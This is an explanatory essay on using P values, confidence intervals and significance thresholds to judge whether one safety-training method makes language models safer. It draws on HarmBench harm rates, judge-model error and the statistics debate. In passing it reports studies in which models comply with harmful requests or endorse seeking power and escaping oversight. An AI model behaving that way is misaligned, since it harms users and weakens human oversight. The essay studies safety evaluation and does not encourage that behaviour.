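# Can Statistical Significance Show That One Training Method Makes an AI Model Safer Than Another?

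## What a P value says about two safety-trained models

Researchers call a result statistically significant when its P value, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the data, falls below a cut-off, usually 0.05. Researchers in medicine and psychology have relied on this label for most of a century, and statisticians have argued about it for nearly as long. AI safety researchers now use it too, often to support a claim that one training method makes a language model safer than another does.

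A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer a user's request, or prompt. Developers then train the model further, partly so that it will refuse or answer carefully when someone asks for help with a weapon or a fraud. A training intervention is a change to the training data, objective or procedure meant to alter the model's behavior. Many safety papers compare two such interventions.

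OpenAI published one such comparison in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) compared refusal training, which teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, with a newer method that rewards the most helpful answer a safety policy allows. They built two models that differed only in their safety training, gave both about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, drew four responses to each prompt and had another model grade every response as safe or unsafe. For 2,000 prompts from the same pool, human reviewers also rated the responses on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). The new method averaged 2.57 and refusal training 2.51, with P below 0.001. The abstract states that the new training "improves safety." That claim applies to the training method wherever it is used, so it is broader than the measured result, a 0.06-point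 difference between two particular models.

### From two methods to two harm rates

A training run is one execution of a training procedure, and it produces one trained model, or checkpoint. Every run involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. The same procedure with a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Because runs are expensive, a paper may report only one model per method.

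The researchers then test each model on a set of prompts, often HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The model may answer each prompt once with its most probable text, or several times with some randomness. A judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, labels each response as harmful or not. The harm rate is the share of prompts that get a response labeled harmful. Researchers who treat the prompts as attacks call it the attack success rate.

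Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) of ETH Zurich followed this pattern in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They trained several open models on multilingual safety data and compared each with its earlier version. For Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on a multilingual HarmBench fell from 15.9% to 1.7% after the first stage of training. One model judged all the responses. Two judges from another model family then re-scored 5,000 of them, and the main results kept the same direction.

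Some teams also have people label responses. *SafeStart* (2026), which studies cheaper ways to run models rather than training methods, measures harm as the share of 472 requests whose response a judge model labels harmful. Two annotators who did not know which condition each response came from also labeled 587 responses and agreed with each other on 97.3% of them.

### Fifty harmful responses against thirty

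Suppose a team trains one model with method A and one with method B, and gives each 500 prompts. A judge labels 30 of A's responses harmful and 50 of B's. The harm rates are 6% and 10%, a difference of 4 percentage points in A's favor.

Two equally safe models would almost always show some difference too, because both counts depend on which prompts are drawn and which responses are sampled. The null hypothesis is that the two methods have the same true harm rate. If they do, the best estimate of that rate comes from pooling all 1,000 responses, of which 80, or 8%, were harmful.

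The next quantity is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a share p over n prompts it is √(p(1 − p)/n), a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends reporting beside every score of this yes-or-no kind. For a difference between two shares the squared errors add:

√(0.08 × 0.92/500 + 0.08 × 0.92/500) = 0.0172, or 1.72 points.

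The observed difference is therefore 4/1.72 = 2.33 standard errors from zero. This ratio is the test statistic, z. Under the null hypothesis, and with samples this large, z closely follows the bell curve, so the probability of a value above 2.33 is 0.010, and the probability of a value below −2.33 is the same. Because a difference in either direction would have counted, we add the two probabilities to get a two-sided P value of 0.020.

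*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the P value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption of the statistical model were correct, including the null hypothesis. So 0.020 is the probability of data at least this extreme under those assumptions. It is not the probability that the two methods are equally safe, or that luck alone produced the 4-point difference. The calculation assumes that luck alone produced the difference, so its result cannot be the probability that this assumption is true.

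A P value also does not give the size of the difference, so researchers use a confidence interval to estimate it. The interval does not assume that the two rates are equal, so each model keeps its own standard error, 1.06 points for A and 1.34 for B. Together these give a standard error of √(1.06² + 1.34²) = 1.711 points for the difference. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 4 ± 3.354, or about 0.6 to 7.4 points. Testing any value in this range as the true difference would give a P value above 0.05. The low end means about 3 fewer harmful responses in 500 prompts and the high end about 37, which would matter very differently to someone choosing a method. The 95% describes the procedure, because over many valid uses 95% of such intervals contain the true difference. This particular interval either contains it or does not.

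The team should set its significance threshold before the study, even though it uses the threshold only after calculating the P value. Greenland and colleagues stress that the cut-off is part of a study's design, while the P value is part of its results. If the team fixed 0.05 beforehand, it may now call its result significant. A significance test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a P value below the threshold when the null hypothesis is true, and a false negative is a P value above the threshold when a real difference exists. With a threshold of 0.05, false positives occur in about 5% of tests of true null hypotheses if every other assumption holds. The chance that a given significant result is a false positive can be much higher or lower than 5%.

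Power is the probability that a test will find a statistically significant difference if the true difference has a given size. If the true rates are 10% and 6%, a test with 500 prompts per model has a power of about 65%, so about one in three repetitions would not reach significance even if the study were run correctly. Miller's sample-size formula gives about 720 prompts per model for 80% power, assuming the two models' answers are uncorrelated.

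### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The two harm rates alone don't show whether 0.020 is the right P value. The standard error above is calculated as if the 500 responses were independent, but prompt sets often contain near-copies of the same request. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts by translating them and refilling templates, and a model that complies with one wording of a request is more likely than usual to comply with another. Suppose the team's 500 prompts are 50 requests in ten wordings each. If all ten wordings always drew the same verdict, the sample would provide only as much information as 50 prompts, so z would drop to 0.74 and P would rise to 0.46. Real prompt sets fall between this extreme and full independence. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that standard errors were three times as large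 when they were calculated to allow for such clusters.

Dependence can also help the team. Researchers usually give both models the same prompts, and some prompts are harder to refuse than others. Say 20 of the 500 prompts drew a harmful response from both models, 30 only from B, and 10 only from A. The harm rates are still 10% and 6%. A paired test uses just the 40 prompts on which the models differed and gives z = (30 − 10)/√40 = 3.16 and P = 0.0016. Miller recommends the paired analysis wherever it is feasible.

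In *Safety Game*, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) used McNemar's test, a test of this kind, to evaluate a method that picks among a model's candidate answers without retraining it. On a large safety benchmark, they found P below 0.0001 against almost every rival method and reported "statistically decisive improvements." But on one of their five models, the new method scored 39.0% and the best rival scored 44.6%, and a two-sided P value is small whether the new method is clearly better or clearly worse.

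The calculation also takes the judge's labels as the truth. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what follows when they are not. Let TPR be the share of truly harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. A model with true harm rate α then has an expected measured rate of

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

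In their example, two systems both have a true harm rate of 0.5, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. But the expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system. It catches 76% of the harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

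The same thing can happen at the low harm rates of safety-trained models. If A and B both gave harmful responses to 5% of prompts, and the judge caught all of those but wrongly flagged 1% of A's harmless responses and 5% of B's, the measured rates would be about 6% and 10%. More prompts would only make the P value smaller. This is a real concern for training interventions, which can change the style of a model's answers as well as their substance. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mislabeled a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Small errors also matter when the P value is close to the threshold. If the judge had labeled three more of A's responses harmful, P would have been 0.051.

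The harm rates do not show whether two further assumptions hold. The formula ignores variation between training runs, so it assumes that each method would always produce the same model. It also assumes that the team chose the prompts, the judge and the pair of models before seeing any results. Greenland and colleagues count this second assumption among those a P value tests, so a small P value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, or that somebody chose this comparison because its P value was small.

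### Three claims in the word "safer"

We don't need a test to say that 50 is more than 30, because that only describes what happened. Saying that A is safer is a broader claim, and it can mean at least three things.

A P value of 0.020 can mean that these two checkpoints differ on these prompts. NIST's *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in February 2026, separates performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models may differ significantly on the exact questions but not on the wider population. Miller's formulas treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population, so the P value they give concerns how the same two checkpoints would differ on other prompts of the same sort. That assumption is open to doubt, because a benchmark may not be a random sample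 of any larger population.

"Safer" can also mean that method A tends to produce safer models than method B when training is repeated. A developer choosing between methods needs to know whether this is true, and Yuan and colleagues word their conclusion this way. With one checkpoint per method, the sample size for each method is one. *SHARD* (2026), which presents another safety-training method, reports that retraining every model from several seeds was beyond the team's computing budget. The team instead sampled one trained model five times per prompt, which measures variation between responses but not between training runs. *DACE* (2026) repeats its safety training from three seeds on one of its three models, but most of its tables use results from a single run.

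It can also mean that people who rely on A's model experience less harm. Yuan and colleagues come closer to measuring this than a benchmark does, because their prompts came from real users. But users also hold long conversations with models and give them tools. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton researchers on a NIST draft, points to a growing number of field reports of a gap between AI agents' performance on benchmarks and in deployment. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST program that runs field tests with human users alongside tests of the model itself.

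Models can also cause more than one kind of harm in use. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained models on three sets of written principles. The models that learned to be subordinate to human authority were the least inclined to endorse seeking power or escaping oversight, but the most willing to help with harmful requests on HarmBench. The paper reports statistically significant differences in both directions, and no statistical test can determine which harm should count for more.

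The P value of 0.020 comes from two checkpoints, one set of prompts and one judge. Statisticians who accept the arithmetic disagree about whether falling below a threshold of 0.05 makes it support for the narrow claim about those two checkpoints, and whether any threshold could support the claim about the methods that produced them.

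## Greenland's case against the threshold

Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts the calculation that gives a P value of 0.020 for 50 harmful responses against 30. He objects when a researcher compares 0.020 with 0.05 and announces that method A makes models safer.

In their 2016 guide, which accompanied the American Statistical Association's statement on P values, Greenland and colleagues list 25 misreadings of P values, confidence intervals and power. They call sorting results into "significant" and "nonsignificant" an "especially pernicious statistical practice." Much of their argument depends on what a P value tests.

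### A test of every assumption at once

A P value depends on the null hypothesis and on all the other assumptions of the statistical model, which Greenland (2025), in *Statistical methods*, calls auxiliary assumptions. A small P value is evidence against the null hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions taken together.

For the safety team, the assumptions behind the P value include independent prompts, a judge that errs equally often on both methods, and a comparison that nobody chose for its small P value. If P is 0.020, method A may really be safer. But the judge may also be lenient toward A's style of writing, or the team may have tried five judges and reported the one with the lowest P value. P is 0.020 in each case, so the team can't tell from it which assumption failed. A large P value is just as ambiguous, because a violated assumption can also hide a real difference.

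Naimi (2026), in *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context*, describes a medical trial with this problem. Researchers compared tofacitinib, a drug for a type of spinal arthritis, with a placebo, and patients rated their own improvement without being told which they had received. But tofacitinib changes blood test results and has recognizable side effects, so some patients may have guessed that they were taking it and reported improvement because they expected to improve. Naimi thinks the drug's risks justified a threshold stricter than 0.05, but points out that no threshold could fix this flaw. Nor could a threshold correct the bias of a judge model that favors one training method's style.

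This is one reason Greenland doesn't support a well-known proposal to lower the conventional threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Matthews (2026), in *The ASA p-value statement 10 years on*, reports that critics also found the new number as arbitrary as the old one and warned that researchers would need much larger studies or would miss more real effects.

### Four misreadings

**Significance as proof of an effect.** Greenland and colleagues warn that in a large study, a tiny effect or a small violation of an assumption can produce a significant result. If a team used 50,000 prompts per model and found harm rates of 6.0% and 6.4%, P would be 0.009. A judge that wrongly flagged one extra response in every 250 from the second model could account for the whole difference.

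**Non-significance as proof of no effect.** In his talk *Tackling dichotomania (p<0.05) and other statistical diseases in pursuit of better science* (2026), John Carlin, a biostatistician and co-author of the 2016 guide, discusses a trial of simvastatin. Patients on the drug averaged 12.6 days without a ventilator, and patients on placebo averaged 11.5. P was 0.21, and the published conclusion was that the drug "did not improve clinical outcomes." But the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 2.8 days, which includes the 2.6-day benefit the investigators had designed the trial to detect. Carlin reads the result as uncertain evidence of a possible benefit.

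This mistake can be dangerous in safety work, where a developer often hopes to find no difference. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for a commercial purpose and tests it on 100 harmful prompts before and after. The model gives 6 harmful responses before and 10 after (P = 0.30), so the developer reports no significant increase in harm. Yet a true increase of 8 percentage points would fit these data as well as no increase. Several nonsignificant results can also be significant when combined. Greenland and colleagues calculate that five studies with P = 0.10 each give a combined P of 0.01.

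The 5% significance threshold is not the chance that a particular significant finding is wrong. If the null hypothesis is true and a researcher rejects it, the chance of error is 100%. The share of significant findings that are false depends on how many of the tested null hypotheses are true.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 training interventions with 500 prompts per model. Ten of them lower the harm rate from 10% to 6%, and the other 90 do nothing. With a threshold of 0.05 and power of about 65%, six or seven of the ten will reach significance, and so will four or five of the 90. About 40% of the significant results are false positives. If 50 of the interventions worked, the share would be about 7% at the same threshold. This is why Greenland and colleagues insist that nobody can derive the probability of a hypothesis from statistical methods alone.

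Two studies can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold even when they find the same effect. Greenland and colleagues imagine two randomized trials that both find a difference of exactly 3 between the treatment groups. One has a standard error of 2, so its test statistic is 3/2 = 1.5 and P = 0.13. The other is more precise, with a standard error of 1, so its test statistic is 3/1 = 3 and P = 0.003. A reader who checks only the threshold will see a conflict. The proper comparison is a test of the difference between the two results, which here is zero, with P = 1.

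The same could happen with safety results. If a second team repeated the comparison of A and B with 200 prompts per model and found 12 harmful responses against 20, the harm rates would again be 6% and 10%. But P would be 0.14, so someone might report that the finding failed to replicate.

Greenland (2026) gives a published example in his lecture slides, *Meta-statistics*. A 2016 study of statins, which lower cholesterol, found that people with at least 90 prescriptions had 0.75 times the odds of glioma, a brain tumor, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.17. Because the interval included 1, which would mean no association, the investigators reported a "null association" and said that their findings did not support the earlier evidence. The two earlier studies had found ratios of 0.72 and 0.76. Combining all three studies gives a ratio of 0.75, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.90 and P = 0.0016.

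### Why good studies disagree about significance

Sound studies of the same real difference often split this way. If two teams each run a study with 80% power, the chance that both reach significance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the chance that neither does is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In the remaining 32% of cases, only one study reaches significance, and the two teams seem to contradict each other.

The 500-prompt comparison has less power than that. At 65% power, both teams would reach significance about 42% of the time and exactly one would do so about 46% of the time, so a split is the most likely outcome.

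Amrhein (2017), in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, argues that P values vary more than most researchers realize, and cites the psychologist Geoff Cumming's calculation that if a first study gives P = 0.05, the P value of a replication has an 80% probability of falling between 0.00008 and 0.44. In a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, 63 of the originals had P values below 0.02, but only 26 of those had a P value below 0.05 when repeated. Some of the original results were probably false positives or exaggerations, so chance variation doesn't explain all of that drop.

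Amrhein also explains how a threshold makes published effects look too large. In a comparison with 500 prompts per model and harm rates around 8%, a difference must reach about 3.4 percentage points to be significant. If the true difference is 2 points, any significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least about 70%. A reader who sees only the significant results will overestimate how well the method works, even if every team calculated its harm rates correctly.

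### What Greenland would report instead

Greenland would keep the P value but drop the threshold. He would also have researchers report the exact P value, because "P < 0.05" doesn't distinguish 0.049 from 0.0001. Greenland and colleagues make an exception for very small values, such as those below 0.001, because most methods of calculating them are too inaccurate for the exact figure to mean much.

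He would then calculate P values for other effect sizes. Amrhein and Greenland (2022), in *Discuss practical importance of results based on interval estimates and p-value functions*, object to the common belief that a P value must always test the hypothesis of no effect. For any hypothetical difference β, a researcher can subtract β from the estimate b and divide by the standard error:

z = (b − β)/SE.

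In the running example b is 4 points and SE is 1.711 points, which gives these results:

| Hypothetical true difference (B minus A) | P value | S-value, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.02 | 5.7 |
| 1 point | 0.08 | 3.7 |
| 2 points | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| 4 points | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 6 points | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| 8 points | 0.02 | 5.7 |

A true difference of 8 points fits the data as well as no difference, so anyone who rejects zero because of its low P value should reject 8 for the same reason. A difference of 1 point, which might be too small to justify switching methods, has P = 0.08 and so would not be rejected at the usual threshold. Reporting only P = 0.020 for the null hypothesis omits how well these other differences fit the data.

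The last column contains the S-value, or surprisal, which is the P value on a different scale:

S = −log₂(P).

The unit is the bit, which Greenland explains with coin tosses. Suppose we suspect that a coin favors heads. Each head in an unbroken run adds one bit of information against the hypothesis that the coin doesn't favor heads. P = 0.05 corresponds to about 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row. The team's P value, 0.0197 before rounding, corresponds to about 5.7 bits, slightly less than six heads in a row. Such a run gives some reason for suspicion, but most people would want to see more tosses before accusing anyone of cheating.

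Equal steps on the S-value scale represent equal amounts of information, which isn't true of P values. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, notes that a fall in P from 0.04 to 0.01 adds 2 bits, while a fall from 0.94 to 0.91 adds about 0.05. The scale also shows that a significant result and a nonsignificant one can differ by little information. Three more harmful labels for A would raise P to 0.051 and lower the S-value from 5.7 to 4.3 bits, a loss of between one and two coin tosses' worth of information.

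S-values depend on the auxiliary assumptions as much as P values do. The 4-point difference gives only 1.1 bits of information against the null hypothesis in the extreme case of 50 requests in ten wordings each, but 9.3 bits in the paired analysis. Readers therefore learn little from a team's report of 5.7 bits unless the team also says how it treated the prompts.

Greenland calls confidence intervals "compatibility intervals." He would call every difference in the 95% interval, from 0.6 to 7.4 points, reasonably compatible with the data, given the auxiliary assumptions. He avoids the older name because the 95% coverage rate holds only if those assumptions are true, and he calls the interval an "overconfidence interval" when they are doubtful.

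Renaming the interval doesn't stop people from using its ends as a threshold. A difference of 0.7 points lies inside it, with P = 0.054, and a difference of 0.5 lies outside, with P = 0.041, yet the data are almost equally compatible with both. Rovetta, who shares Greenland's general view, has found writers who call every value inside the interval compatible and every value outside it incompatible, which brings back the old division into significant and nonsignificant.

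The 2016 guide ends with seven guidelines, most of which apply directly to a safety paper. Greenland and colleagues ask readers to look at effect sizes, interval limits and exact P values, and to examine how the researchers chose the results they present. They tell authors never to claim that a nonsignificant result supports the null hypothesis, even if the test had high power. They recommend using intervals to see which hypotheses the data can distinguish, and pooling several studies of the same question instead of counting how many were significant. They ask anyone who gives a probability for a hypothesis to state what outside information went into it. Finally, they ask researchers to report the full sequence of events behind a result, including the original analysis plan, the reasons for excluding any data and every analysis they ran.

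Under these guidelines, the team would report both harm rates, the difference between them with its interval, and the exact P value. It would say that these figures assume independent prompts and equal judge errors. It would also list any other judges, prompt sets and checkpoints it had tried, since that list might matter more than the numbers to someone choosing between training methods.

### Descriptions and decisions

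These criticisms of the threshold do not call for banning P values. One psychology journal did ban them, along with confidence intervals, and the 2016 guide mentions that ban without recommending it. In *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, Greenland (2023) defends the P value against statisticians who say it cannot measure evidence, arguing that they have confused two different quantities.

A divergence P value describes one set of data by showing where the gap between the data and the model's predictions ranks among the gaps expected under the model. Greenland compares it to an applicant's percentile on a college entrance exam. The percentile describes one performance, and an admissions office needs other information to decide whom to admit.

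A researcher using a decision P value fixes a maximum false-positive rate, α, before the study and rejects the hypothesis if p ≤ α. The decision P value is the smallest α at which this rule would reject the hypothesis given the observed data. Statisticians judge such a rule by its error rates over many possible samples, so they choose the version with the most power.

For a simple hypothesis such as "no difference," the two P values are usually the same, but they can differ when the hypothesis covers a range. Suppose the team regards any difference of up to 1 point as negligible and tests the hypothesis that the true difference lies between −1 and 1. The divergence P value is the highest P value for any difference in that range, which is 0.080, at a difference of 1 point. The standard decision procedure that Greenland discusses instead averages the P values at the two ends of the range, 0.080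 and 0.003, to get 0.042. With a threshold of 0.05, the team would then reject the whole range from −1 to 1 but not a difference of exactly 1, even though that difference is in the range.

This makes no sense as a measure of evidence, because a broad hypothesis cannot fit the data worse than one of its own special cases. It is still defensible as a decision rule, since it keeps the stated false-positive rate and detects more real differences. Greenland concludes that researchers who want to summarize evidence should use the divergence P value.

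The distinction also matters for selected results. If the team tried 20 comparisons and published the one with P = 0.020, a decision rule based on that number would have a false-positive rate far above 5%, but the divergence P value would still correctly describe the gap between these data and this model. In *Connecting Simple and Precise P-values to Complex and Ambiguous Realities*, his reply to comments on the paper, Greenland (2023) likens this cautious reading to reporting the time shown on a clock without claiming that the clock is right.

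A P value read only as a description stays true however the team chose its comparison, but for the same reason it can't show whether A is safer, which is what the reader of a safety paper wants to know. Greenland accepts this and calls the descriptive reading "inferentially mute." Any conclusion about safety has to come from further information about how the team produced and selected the result.

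Greenland accepts that thresholds can work as intended in one situation, when researchers fix α in advance and the design and conduct of the study enforce every other assumption. The rule will then reject a true hypothesis in at most α of all possible samples. The statistical model must describe the whole process that produced the data, so a plan written in advance is not enough by itself. Greenland thinks that studies of human populations rarely meet this standard, since people refuse to take part, drop out or misreport what they did.

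Safety researchers can come closer than epidemiologists to meeting the assumptions behind a significance test. They can draw prompts at random from a fixed pool, give every prompt to both models, and write the analysis code before they see any responses. No model drops out of the study. But it is harder to ensure that the judge errs equally on both models' responses, and random prompts don't make two checkpoints representative of the methods that produced them.

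Even in the ideal case, the threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. Naimi contrasts the tofacitinib trial with a trial of low-dose aspirin for women who had lost pregnancies. Aspirin is cheap, doctors know its risks well, and many were already prescribing it for this purpose, so a false positive would have done little harm. Tofacitinib can cause serious infections and cancer, yet both trials used a threshold of 0.05. A looser threshold could have allowed a smaller aspirin trial, and Naimi estimates that enrolling 200 fewer participants would have saved about $1.6 million.

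The usual 5% threshold and 80% power allow a false-negative rate of 20%, four times the false-positive rate. That may suit a developer who is deciding whether to pay for a new training method. It's a poor choice for checking whether an update has made a model more dangerous, because a missed effect is likely to do more harm than a false alarm. When false negatives are the more harmful error, Greenland, following Jerzy Neyman, a founder of hypothesis testing, recommends that researchers swap the two hypotheses. The developer would then start by assuming that the update increased harm by some stated amount, and would need evidence to reject that assumption.

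### Ten years of trying to drop the threshold

Some critics go further than Greenland and doubt that even a continuous P value is a good measure of evidence, mainly because the null hypothesis is nearly always false. Two training methods will hardly ever have exactly the same harm rate, and no measurement is free of systematic error. Evidence against such a hypothesis, they say, is evidence against something nobody believed. Like Greenland, they don't want to ban the P value, but they would give it no priority over earlier studies, the quality of the data, the plausibility of the mechanism, and the costs and benefits of acting.

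Greenland meets part of this objection by calculating P values for effects that somebody might expect. But in his 2026 slides he is pessimistic about what any statistical reform can achieve. He blames "dichotomania," the urge to turn every continuous result into a yes or no, and "nullism," the habit of reading ambiguous results as support for no effect. He traces both to researchers, sponsors and editors with a stake in the answer, some of whom want a significant result and others a nonsignificant one. He concludes that the main problems of P values would affect any statistic that replaced them. For example, an S-value chosen from 20 candidates would mislead readers just as much as a P value chosen the same way.

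Greenland's vocabulary has spread among people who write about methods. A review of inference reform, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), lists compatibility readings and S-values among the tools that came into wider use over the past decade. Everyday practice has changed much less. In his August 2026 talk, Carlin cited a survey of biomedical papers in which the share of full-text articles that report P values rose from 5.2% in 1990 to 53.3% in 2025. Since 1998, between 94% and 98% of the articles with P values have reported at least one at or below 0.05.

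Carlin also described an exchange with the medical journal *JAMA* over a paper that had a risk ratio of 1.05, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.10. An editor asked for a third decimal place in the P value, to make clear that it was slightly above 0.05. The published version had the same estimate, with an interval from 0.999 to 1.098 and P = 0.054. The editor also insisted on a statement that the result "did not meet statistical significance."

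Carlin is less willing than Greenland to make an exception for rules fixed in advance. Investigators often specify one primary comparison and one threshold before a clinical trial begins, and he grants that this enforces discipline. He still calls the resulting verdicts illogical and misleading, because no single trial can determine whether a treatment's effect is zero. He would have investigators estimate the size of the effect and leave recommendations to a separate step.

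## The case for thresholds with controlled error rates

A team that follows Carlin's advice reports an estimate and an interval but never has to state which results would have counted against method A. Defenders of significance thresholds think science needs researchers to make that commitment. Their case starts from a theory that Neyman and Egon Pearson developed from the late 1920s onward.

### A rule for many uses

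Their theory concerns decision rules, which Greenland distinguishes from descriptive P values. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a hypothesis to test, an alternative to it and the maximum false-positive rate α, and then adopts the rule with the most power. With α at 0.05 and 500 prompts per model, the safety team would claim a difference if the harm rates differ by more than about 3.4 percentage points.

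If laboratories apply this rule to 1,000 pairs of equally safe training methods and the other assumptions hold, they will make about 50 false claims, whatever anyone believed about the methods beforehand. A developer, a regulator and a rival company may never agree on how promising a method looked initially, but they can agree on a rule and check whether the developer followed it. However, α is the expected rate of false claims across all 1,000 comparisons, not the probability that a particular claim is false.

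A significance test can use a hypothesis other than "no difference." *Statistical significance and its critics* (Mayo and Hand, 2022), a defense of the tests by a philosopher and a statistician, cites an AstraZeneca vaccine trial that tested the hypothesis that efficacy was no more than 30%. The safety team could likewise test the hypothesis that A lowers the harm rate by at most 1 percentage point. With 30 harmful responses against 50, the one-sided P value for that hypothesis is 0.04.

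The founders, Neyman and Pearson, also gave the threshold less weight than many of their followers do. They doubted that their judgment of a single sample would ever change if they learned that its P value was 0.03 or 0.06 instead of 0.05. Erich Lehmann, Neyman's first student, advised researchers to report the exact P value so that readers could apply their own thresholds.

### Severity

Mayo and Hand wrote in response to a 2019 editorial in *The American Statistician* that told researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant." They warn against the same misreadings that Greenland does, but they don't think misuse justifies discarding a tool. This argument is weak by itself, because a tool that trained people have misused for decades may be a poor one.

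Their better argument is that researchers haven't tested a claim unless they can name a result that would fail to support it. Someone who calls a P value "reasonably small" without naming a cut-off is still using one, and can move it after seeing the data.

Mayo develops this idea into a standard of evidence that she calls severity. Data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have revealed its flaws, if it had any. If a judge model labels every response harmless, a harm rate of zero is no evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would have received the same result.

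The safety team can calculate severity for its own result. Take the claim that A lowers the harm rate by more than γ points. Its severity is the probability that the team would have seen a difference smaller than 4 points if the true difference were only γ:

severity = Φ((4 − γ)/1.711),

where 1.711 is the standard error and Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a value.

| Claim about the true difference (B minus A) | Severity |
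|---|---|
| More than 0 points | 0.99 |
| More than 1 point | 0.96 |
| More than 2 points | 0.88 |
| More than 3 points | 0.72 |
| More than 5 points | 0.28 |

The result is good evidence that A's harm rate is lower and poor evidence that it is lower by more than 5 points.

The same method guards against reading too much into a nonsignificant result. For the fine-tuned model whose harmful responses rose from 6 to 10 in 100, the claim that harm did not increase has a severity of only 0.15.

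These figures contain the same information as Greenland's P values for different effect sizes. His two-sided P value for a true difference of 1 point is 0.08, and subtracting half of that from 1 gives the severity of 0.96 in the table. The remaining dispute is over whether any difference is ever ruled out. Mayo and Hand argue that a researcher who calls values outside a 95% compatibility interval incompatible with the data is still using a threshold. A researcher who only calls some values more compatible than others never rules any out.

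### Why severity rules out hidden selection

Severity depends on what the team would have done with other data, as well as on the data it got. If a team plans one comparison between equally safe methods, it has a 2% chance of getting a P value of 0.020 or lower. If it makes 20 independent comparisons and reports only the lowest P value, that chance rises to 33%. A claim that would turn up a third of the time when the methods are equally safe has not passed a severe test. Mayo and Hand call selective reporting the most damaging mistake, and say that a P value calculated without regard to the selection is not a genuine P value.

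Some statisticians reject this reasoning. Mayo and Hand quote Steven Goodman, who wrote that adjusting a measure of evidence for considerations "that have nothing to do with the data" makes no scientific sense. They trace this objection to the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence about an unknown quantity lies in how probable the observed data are under each of its possible values. Under this principle, the other 19 comparisons don't change what the published one shows. Mayo and Hand answer that selection does have to do with the data, because it changes how capable the method was of exposing an error.

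Greenland is closer to Mayo here than their slogans suggest, because neither would accept 0.020 as support for calling the method "safer" until the team had disclosed the other 19 comparisons. Greenland would still call 0.020 a P value, but only as a description that supports no conclusion by itself.

They do disagree about whether thresholds encourage such selection. Critics say that researchers hunt for P values below 0.05 because journals and sponsors reward them. Mayo and Hand reply that people can hunt for an impressive value of any statistic, and that they are harder to hold to account without a threshold set in advance. They cite Scott Harkonen, the chief executive of the drug company InterMune, who announced that a drug improved survival in a fatal lung disease. The trial had missed its primary endpoint, and the reported benefit came from a subgroup Harkonen found by searching the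 unblinded data. A US court convicted him of wire fraud. In a later appeal, his side argued that the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on P values had discredited the theory behind the conviction. The case partly supports both sides, because the threshold didn't prevent the misleading announcement, but the planned endpoint gave prosecutors a standard to compare it with.

The American Statistical Association's executive director had co-written the 2019 editorial, so the association's president, Karen Kafadar, set up a task force to address the concern that readers would take the editorial for official policy. The resulting *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) concludes that P values and significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, "are important tools that should not be abandoned." It calls thresholds helpful when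 people have to act, but asks researchers to base them on the goals of the study and the consequences of a wrong decision, which gives little support to a safety team that used 0.05 out of habit. It also warns that highlighting a few persuasive results can distort the evidence, even when a paper reports the others too.

### Claims that can turn out wrong

The 2019 editorial introduced 43 articles on what should replace "p < 0.05." Daniël Lakens, who studies research methods at Eindhoven University of Technology, read all of them. In *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05* (2024), he points out that none seriously engaged with the philosophy of science, although the right statistical method depends on what scientists are trying to do.

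Many researchers want to make claims that others can refute. No finite number of responses can strictly contradict a claim about a model's true harm rate, because chance could produce any count. Researchers who want refutable claims must therefore agree beforehand on which results they will treat as a refutation. Philosophers call this approach methodological falsificationism, and Lakens argues that a threshold such as 0.05 is defensible within it. On his blog, Lakens accepts that other researchers only want to describe or estimate something, and they may have no use for a threshold.

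This defense works only if the teams agree on a sensible standard for refutation. If every nonsignificant repetition counted as a failure, the second team's 200-prompt study would refute A's advantage, even though it found exactly the same harm rates as the first study. The teams would do better to agree on the smallest difference that matters and test against that. Lakens notes that this was the most common recommendation among the 43 articles, and that it still ends in a yes-or-no claim. He thinks few fields have adopted it because working out which effects would matter takes a lot of time.

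### A threshold of 0.005

Other defenders of thresholds think 0.05 is too lenient. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) proposed a threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. Results between 0.005 and 0.05, such as the safety team's 0.020, would count as "suggestive."

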